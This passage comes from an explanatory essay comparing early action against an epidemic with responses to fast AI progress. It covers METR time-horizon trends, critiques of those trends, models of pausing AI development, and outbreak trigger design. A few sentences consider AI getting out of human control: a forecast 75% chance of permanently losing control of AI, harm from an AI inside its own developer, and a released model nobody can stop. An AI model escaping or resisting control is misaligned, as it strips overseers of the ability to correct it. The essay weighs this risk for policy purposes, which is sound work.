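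Their curve fitted the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. In their fit, an error of ten minutes counts the same for GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, as for a model with a horizon of two hours. The curve can therefore miss the early models' horizons by a large factor and still have a low mean squared error, so the latest few models largely determine its shape.

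A logistic curve levels off at twice the height it has at its inflection point. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so the fitted ceiling was probably no higher than about four and a half hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of the range was above the ceiling. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but a horizon of 27 hours in November is far above the ceiling too.

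Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data often put the ceiling too low. METR rejects logistic fits partly because early data determine the ceiling poorly.

The second model in the paper is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

where h is the time horizon and b is the capability of the basic AI model, which improves with more data and larger models. The gain from *reasoning*, r, comes from training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI released the first model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale.

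When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. As an invented example, suppose the horizon is the product of a factor for the basic model, which doubles once a year, and a factor for reasoning, which doubles three times a year. The horizon then doubles every three months. If the basic model stops improving, the horizon still doubles every four months, and someone watching only the horizon would hardly notice the change. If reasoning levels off too, growth stops unless a third technology has taken over.

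Ge and colleagues estimated that the basic model reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November update shows no such plateau, but the two forecasts had begun to diverge less than five months earlier, and the new tasks make a modest slowdown hard to detect.

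Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible. In their second model, growth continues only if another advance as large as reasoning arrives in time. They leave the question of whether one will to people who know the technology.

### Does each doubling mean the same?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, have a different objection to METR's chart. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they show that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same improvement each time. They don't dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

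METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without this assumption, and their model predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

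The same could happen with longer tasks. If tasks of 100 and 1,000 hours turned out to be almost equally hard, a small improvement in AI would raise the horizon sharply. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving as fast as before.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability on a scale where every extra point multiplies its odds of success at any task by the same factor. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in hours and roughly linear in points of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike heat, which has degrees Celsius, AI has no measure whose units always represent the same amount of improvement.

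In an outbreak, the official measures the harm directly by counting patients. If the number of seriously ill patients doubles, the city needs twice as many beds. But nobody knows how much more dangerous AI becomes, if at all, when the time horizon doubles.

### From task length to harm

The argument for acting early requires a harm that grows exponentially, but a long time horizon is not itself a harm. An AI that can do longer tasks might carry out a longer cyberattack, but it might also find and fix the weaknesses that attackers use. The harm also depends on who uses the AI and for what.

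The horizon may not measure useful work well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tasks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, real work would be 18 or 19 months behind the benchmark, and the argument for acting early would apply later but just as strongly. But Naam finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

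Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no AI could reach an 80% success rate. Still, METR has found similar weaknesses in its own tests. When it asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

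AI progress also has a different cause. An outbreak grows because each patient infects others, even if nobody wants it to. AI has improved largely because companies keep paying for more chips and research, so progress would slow if they stopped. The analogy with an outbreak gets stronger as AI does more of the research, because each model then helps to produce the next. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

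Slowing AI would also delay whatever medicines, discoveries and services it would have provided, whereas nobody loses anything useful when an outbreak shrinks. This loss grows as AI improves. If the benefits and harms both doubled every 3.6 months, their ratio would stay the same, and growth alone wouldn't show which was larger.

### Unknown thresholds and late evidence

The official with ten cases knew the contact tracers could handle 1,000, but nobody knows at what time horizon AI would become impossible to control, or whether the horizon is the right thing to watch. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 100 hours in about seven months and 10,000 hours (about five years of full-time work) in about 31 months.

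A hundredfold disagreement about the threshold thus changes the deadline by only two years. If safeguards take two years to prepare, someone who believes the danger begins at 10,000 hours should start within seven months, while someone who believes it begins at 100 hours should think they are already late. This is a strong reason to begin preparing soon if the trend continues and such a threshold exists.

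A growing outbreak usually becomes easier to detect, but AI has become harder to measure as it has improved. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks, because too few of those tasks were hard enough for the latest models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference equal to about 13 months of growth at the current rate.

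Outsiders also can't see some of the most useful evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even researchers who saw the redacted evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. Governments that wait for clearer evidence may therefore not get it unless they pay for better tests or require companies to disclose more.

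### The evidence dilemma and resilience

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Measures that governments adopt on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

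These are the same two errors the official faced. The report describes ways to make the dilemma less severe, though it doesn't recommend which error governments should prefer. Some companies and governments are developing early warning systems that would trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. Other schemes would require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. This makes developers responsible for producing the evidence, but it works only if somebody knows how to demonstrate safety.

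Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think there is more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effects of AI will probably unfold over decades, because companies, hospitals and governments take a long time to change how they work. A new AI model may be able to do a job long before anyone trusts it to. On this view, harm grows with adoption, which is slower than the growth in capabilities that METR charts.

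This greatly changes how long one can wait. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was worthwhile for up to about 3.2 doublings. That is just under a year if harm doubles every 3.6 months, but more than six years if it doubles every two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with whatever happens, such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because they think this would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and could leave society more fragile.

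The argument about slow adoption is convincing for harms that come from institutions using AI badly. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI has time to notice its mistakes. The argument is less convincing for harms caused by criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out, or by an AI inside the company that built it. Resilience may still be worth paying for in those cases, but it would have to be in place before the dangerous model was in use.

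### Slowing down as a way of waiting

In an outbreak, waiting to learn means letting the harm grow, but with AI it can mean slowing the growth, because people choose how fast to develop it. Some of their choices are irreversible. If a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Not publishing them leaves the choice open, just as deferring the canal through the Everglades did. The option value of waiting, which was a reason not to close the schools yet, can therefore be a reason to slow AI down.

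As with climate policy, slowing down and pressing ahead can both cause irreversible losses. If slowing AI progress delays a cure, some patients could die before it arrives, and a company that pauses may permanently lose its lead.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that makes the economy more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. Some industries that adopt it won't be able to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that the technology is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it gradually, and usually to speed up over time. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the possible damage also grows faster.

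This result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans showed in 2025 that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using AI when they find a problem.

Both assumptions are realistic for some harms. A hospital could try an AI on a few patients under supervision, discover that it gives bad advice, and withdraw it. Releasing a model to find out whether anyone can control it would be a much worse experiment, because the people running the experiment might be unable to stop it.

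### When a pause lowers the risk

A pause is useful only if somebody learns something during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much they have to learn. In his model, a company can stop making its AI more capable and do safety research instead, but its existing AI may still cause a catastrophe during the pause. Let w be the danger per month from that AI, A the total danger still ahead if development continues, and m the fraction of the later danger that a month of research removes. A short pause lowers the total risk if

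mA > w

The pause is worth more when much of the danger is still ahead and the current AI is fairly safe. In Gan's main example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates programming to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI on the way. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

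Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, which adds up the chance of catastrophe at each moment, given that none has happened yet. A cumulative hazard of A corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−A), so a 75% probability means A is ln 4, or about 1.39. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.0024, the first month of a pause removes about 0.119 of future hazard and adds only 0.0024. If the company keeps doing safety research at its usual rate, pausing stops being worthwhile just before month 16. By then the current AI is already dangerous, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

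The value of m is a guess. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the reduction that the AI Futures Project thinks external safety assessments and a cap on risk could achieve. The example therefore isn't evidence that a pause would work this well. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only makes the danger last longer.

Both A and w rise in proportion to how dangerous AI is overall, so the size of the risk affects whether a pause is worthwhile but not whether it lowers the risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, the same pause would reduce it to about 1.9%. Everyone would still wait a year longer for each improvement in AI, but the risk would fall by about three percentage points instead of 35.

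A company might do better to develop AI further before it pauses, because stronger AI could make safety research more productive and lessons from today's AI might not apply to later versions. Waiting is better only if the protection it adds later outweighs the protection lost in the meantime and any extra danger of pausing with a stronger AI. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which the company switches its capability research to safety research.

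| Safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at first | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 60 points | 60 points |
| As productive as at first | Half | 2 | 44 points | 44 points |
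| Three times as productive | Half | 9 | 45 points | 48 points |

Pausing at once is either the best choice or within about three points of it in all four cases. An official who didn't know which case applied would therefore lose little by pausing early.

A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Gan limits the delay to a year, roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

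Even if safety research were only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, this plan would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, and 13% of the total value over five years. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the one-year limit on delay and Gan's limit on monthly danger. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government can't yet know whether it could meet both limits. The model also includes the rival only as a deadline, so it can't show whether a second company would join the pause or use the year to take the lead.

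## How can one act early and keep learning?

The official with ten cases has more choices than closing the schools today or watching the count for another week. Some steps are such a small burden that they are worth taking even if the outbreak will probably fade. Others do lasting damage and need much better evidence.

| Step | What the city loses if the outbreak fades | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
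| Test contacts and a sample of the public | A little money | Today |
| Train tracers, order tests, draft the closure rules | Some money, though the training may be useful later | Today |
| Close bars and ban large gatherings for two weeks | Two weeks of trade | On moderate evidence |
| Close schools for a term, or vaccinate everyone | Schooling, or the health of people harmed by side effects | On strong evidence |

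Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) propose in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* that planners act on a scientific claim only once the evidence for it passes a confidence threshold. They worry that acting on new findings too soon causes confusion and "whiplash". That is a good reason to set a strict threshold for building sea walls, but the same threshold would be far too strict for a measurement programme, whose purpose is to find out whether the claim is true.

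Training contact tracers is early action because it lets the official do something next week that would otherwise be impossible. It can look like waiting, since no bar closes and no patient gets better. Ordering the swine flu vaccine in March 1976 was early action for the same reason, and would have been even if the government had never vaccinated anyone.

Having several stages can also reduce the time a city spends in lockdown, the strictest stage. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the four-stage system that guided Covid-19 policy in Austin, Texas. Restrictions tightened when average daily hospital admissions passed set thresholds. In simulations of the year from October 2020, with thresholds of 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day, the city typically spent 14 days in lockdown. It typically spent 65 days there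 under a system with only the second-mildest stage and lockdown. Both systems kept the chance of running out of intensive care beds below 3%. Even with four stages, Austin was in the second-strictest stage, which banned indoor dining, on 1 January in 85% of the simulations.

### Setting the trigger

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a prepared action. Suppose the city's hospitals can cope with an outbreak of up to C cases, a response takes L days to stop the growth, and cases double every d days. If there are H cases when the official decides to act, there will be H·2^(L/d) when the growth stops. Setting this equal to C gives the trigger:

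H = C/2^(L/d)

If cases double every four days and the response takes 12 days to work, the outbreak will double three times before the response works. If the hospitals can cope with 8,000 cases, the official should therefore act at 1,000. Many people will think this is too early, because the hospitals could handle eight times as many cases.

If cases really double every three days, they will double four times in those 12 days and reach 16,000, twice what the hospitals can handle. The table shows how large the outbreak gets with this trigger and with one set half as high.

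| True doubling time | Peak if the trigger is 1,000 | Peak if the trigger is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| 4 days | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 days | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 days | 64,000 | 32,000 |

The simplest way to add a margin is to use the shortest doubling time that seems plausible. If that is three days, the trigger is 500. If the doubling time turns out to be four days, the city will have acted four days earlier than necessary. Halving the trigger makes the city act one doubling time earlier, so the same margin means acting fewer days early when growth is fast, which is also when a mistake does the most damage.

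The official also needs a margin for bad data. If the count includes only a share q of cases and is m days old, the trigger for the reported count is

q·C/2^((L + m)/d)

With half of cases reported and a four-day lag, the original trigger of 1,000 becomes 250 reported cases.

Preparation raises the number of cases at which the official must act. If trained tracers and ready-made rules cut the response time from 12 days to eight, the official can wait until there are 2,000 cases. Each day cut from the response time gives the official another day to learn before deciding. But if the response took 39 days, the official would have needed to act at fewer than ten cases and would already be late.

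None of this helps if the response doesn't stop the growth, because the outbreak will eventually pass any limit. A fixed trigger also leaves out much of what the official learns during the outbreak. The Control Smart Algorithm, which Thompson and colleagues reran each week with new data, did better than the best fixed triggers. But a fixed number is easier to write into law, and anyone can check whether the government kept to it.

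### Learning by acting

It can be hard to learn whether a policy works without trying it. In March 2020 Ioannidis complained that nobody knew whether Covid restrictions worked, but a country that waited could learn this only from countries that had already imposed them.

*Learning-by-catching* is an example from pest control. *Learning-by-catching* (2007) models a manager who doesn't know how many animals have invaded, and for whom each control effort can both reduce the population and reveal something about its size. Suppose (with invented figures) that one round of trapping catches 200 animals and an identical second round catches 150. If both rounds catch the same share of the animals present, and N is the number at the start, then

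200/N = 150/(N − 200)

so N is 800, and 450 are left. The manager has learned this while removing 350 of them.

Acting can also hide information, as the hantavirus quarantine did. The official could learn more by closing bars in some districts a week earlier than in others, though people who travel between districts to drink would make the comparison less reliable.

*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) calculates the value of planning to learn during an outbreak. *Adaptive management* means choosing a first action with a plan to monitor the results and change course. The paper's main example is foot-and-mouth disease, which infected animals on 2,026 farms in Great Britain in 2001. Officials culled around seven million animals, and the epidemic cost about £8 billion.

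Shea and colleagues simulated outbreaks among 188,496 British farms without assuming they knew how far the virus tends to spread. Two of the four culling policies they compared were serious contenders. The milder one kills the animals on infected farms and on farms exposed to them, and the harsher one also kills the animals on every neighbouring farm. The table gives the average value of the animals lost, in millions of pounds.

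| How the virus spreads | Milder cull | Harsher cull |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly over short distances | 55 | 82 |
| As in 2001 | 1,901 | 1,162 |
| More evenly over long distances | 221 | 378 |
| Average if all three are equally likely | 726 | 541 |

(The published table has 221 in place of 378, but this seems to be a misprint, because the averages work only with 378.)

An official who had to choose one cull and keep to it should choose the harsher one. If the official could learn how the virus spreads before choosing, the average loss would fall to £480 million, so perfect information is worth about £61 million.

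Nobody can learn this before an outbreak, so Shea and colleagues also considered an official who could change the cull once, after a month. Starting with the milder cull was then better, even though it is the worse choice if the cull can't be changed. This saved £20 million on average, a third of the value of perfect information. Most of the other two-thirds was lost because the disease kept spreading during that month. By their figures, a month of the milder cull adds about £123 million to the losses if the virus spreads as it did in 2001.

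Starting with the milder cull is therefore worthwhile only if the 2001 pattern isn't too likely. When Shea and colleagues gave that pattern a 50% chance, the official's best choice was to start with the harsher cull, and being able to change the cull later saved less than £1 million. They also assumed that a month of monitoring would reveal the true pattern and that changing the cull would be free, both of which favour adaptive management.

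Huberts and Thijssen's model favoured going straight to a full lockdown, but the government in the model already knew R, so it had less to learn from starting with milder measures.

Being able to change course was also valuable in a model of measles. In 2010 Malawi's health ministry responded to an outbreak by vaccinating children under five, then discovered that people as old as 25 were catching the disease. The ministry and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières extended vaccination to children up to 15 in eight districts. Shea and colleagues simulated a similar outbreak with 30,000 vaccinations a day. If the ministry can change the age limit within 90 days, it should start with the under-fives, because that campaign is the quickest. If changing the limit takes much longer, it should start with everyone under ten. Changing the limit after 15 to 60 days prevents 12,000 to 19,000 more cases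 than keeping one limit throughout.

### When "wait and see" suits an invasive species

It can be better to wait if the first step is permanent. Sims and Finnoff (2013), in *When is a “wait and see” approach to invasive species justified?*, modelled a planner who can pay to slow an invader and must decide when to start and how much to slow it. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, applied the model to five species. Each spreads by a steady number of kilometres a year on average, with random fluctuations, and does damage of

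D = D₀·e^(γ(x − x₀))

where x is how far it has spread, x₀ is how far it had spread when people found it, and D₀ is the damage it was doing then. Sims and colleagues set γ at 0.002 per kilometre, so damage doubles every 347 kilometres. The Japanese beetle spreads by about 9 kilometres a year and takes 38 years to cover that distance. The cereal leaf beetle spreads by 87 and takes four.

If the policy is permanent, such as releasing a predator that nobody can recall, the planner should wait until the Japanese beetle has spread 350 kilometres. For two kinds of carp and the muskrat, the distance is between 405 and 442 kilometres. By then, each of these four species is doing at least twice as much damage as at first. But the planner should act against the cereal leaf beetle immediately.

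If the planner can cancel the policy and recover part of its cost, as with a quarantine, it is best to act immediately against all five species, but usually less forcefully than under a permanent policy. For example, the planner should slow the Japanese beetle's spread by about 10% instead of 18%. Sims and colleagues conclude that waiting is hard to justify for most control measures, because governments can adjust them. They assumed that all five species start with the same damage and could spread equally far, so the exact distances shouldn't be used to manage real carp.

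### When triggers fail

Governments don't always act when they reach a trigger. On 3 March 2021 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the leaders of the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake", which would bring back restrictions if new infections reached 100 per 100,000 people in a week (German Federal Government's *Emergency brake to be rigorously applied*). The national figure reached 103.9 on 21 March, up from 79 a week earlier (DW's *Germany's COVID rate exceeds critical 100 in 100,000* (2021)). A week later, Merkel complained that some states still weren't taking the measures they had agreed to (Medical Xpress' *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan* (2021)).

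In April the German parliament made the brake automatic. The German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* explains that restrictions would start two days after a district had been above 100 for three days in a row. The national figure was 164 by the time the law took effect, according to Medical Xpress' *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021). Passing the law before infections rose would have saved about a month. Even an automatic rule needs a margin for its own delays, which here add up to five days. Infections rose by about a fifth in five days at the growth rate of mid-March, but the official's outbreak would more than double in that time.

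New York City followed its trigger for closing schools, then abandoned it. The city had promised to close its schools if 3% of coronavirus tests over a week were positive. On 18 November 2020 the figure was exactly 3.0%, and Mayor Bill de Blasio closed them, according to *Mayor de Blasio Holds Media Availability* (2020), from the Mayor's Office. Many parents protested, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?* (2020). Eleven days later, with the figure at 3.9%, de Blasio dropped the trigger and announced that younger children would return with weekly testing. He said the autumn had proved that schools could be safe, according to the Mayor's Office.

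That is a good reason to change a trigger. But the schools had been open since September, so de Blasio had nearly all of this evidence when he closed them. He could have reviewed the trigger in October, when nobody would have suspected him of giving in to protests. Setting review dates at the start, in line with Neustadt and Fineberg's advice about swine flu, would make such changes easier to trust.

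A trigger can also come too late because the indicator lags behind the harm. In *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022) simulated restrictions in Chicago that began when Covid-19 patients filled a set share of the intensive care beds available to them. With R at 1.14, restrictions that only just brought R below 1 had to begin by the time 60% of these beds were full. With R at 1.28, the limit was 40%, even for restrictions that cut R below 0.75. Starting a week late raised the probability of running out of beds by 10% to 60%, and stricter measures couldn't make up for the delay because many of the next weeks' patients would already have caught the virus.

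One of the real triggers in Illinois was having fewer than 20% of all intensive care beds free. Other patients took up 44% of Chicago's beds on average, so Covid-19 patients would have filled about 64% of the rest when that trigger was reached. That is slightly too late even for the slower epidemic, but the state also watched test results, which could have given an earlier warning.

The best reply to this objection is to choose an earlier indicator and count the remaining lag as part of the response time. Yang and colleagues recommend hospital admissions, because deaths come weeks later and case counts depend on how many people get tested. They also simulated Austin under a rule based on France's, which imposed a lockdown when Covid-19 patients filled more than 60% of intensive care beds. The city ran out of beds in 38% of simulations, compared with 2.7% under the rule based on admissions.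 It also typically spent 39 days in lockdown instead of 14, so waiting longer didn't reduce the restrictions. The admissions rule had an advantage because Yang and colleagues designed it to do well in this model. But *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* also finds that higher triggers lead to more cases without allowing longer breaks from restrictions.

Temporary measures may outlast their purpose. The British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. An end date therefore won't reliably end a measure if renewal becomes routine. End dates probably work better for bar closures than for taxes, because closures reduce government revenue and taxes raise it. Germany's emergency brake had an end date and was about to expire in June 2021, when infections were low, according to The Local's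 *Germany's emergency brake 'set to expire' in June amid low Covid figures* (2021). The official can also set a second trigger for lifting the restrictions, so that keeping them requires a new decision.

Half measures may waste the period when the outbreak is easiest to stop. If closing the bars cuts R from 2 to 1.5, and rounds of infection are four days apart, cases will double every 6.8 days instead of every four. They will then take about 45 days to grow from ten to 1,000, rather than 27. The extra 18 days are valuable if the official uses them to train tracers or learn how the infection spreads. Otherwise, closing the bars will only delay the same epidemic slightly.

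*Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* finds that, for a wide range of cost assumptions, the best policy is either no mitigation or enough to hold R at 1. This is a strong reason not to settle for something in between once the severity of the disease is known. While officials are still learning, a mild first step can be worthwhile, as it was in the foot-and-mouth model, but it should come with a deadline. They could announce, for example, that schools will also close if cases are still doubling weekly after two weeks.

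The deadline matters most when the threat might be eliminated. Pleydell (2022), in *Flattening the curve*, explains that as a pest spreads, the options shrink from eradicating it to containing it and finally to living with it. It is hard to tell when eradication has become impossible, so an official who tries mild measures until they have clearly failed may find it too late for anything else.

Finally, successful prevention can look like overreaction. Infections were low when Germany's brake was about to expire. Supporters could credit the brake, but critics could say infections would have fallen anyway because of vaccination and warmer weather.

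To make such disputes easier to settle, the official can publish forecasts with and without the measures before they start, and keep testing people afterwards. If hardly anyone outside the original group was ever infected, the alarm was probably false. The official should also tell people the odds. For example, an official who closes the bars because of a 10% chance of an epidemic should say on the first day that the closure will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.
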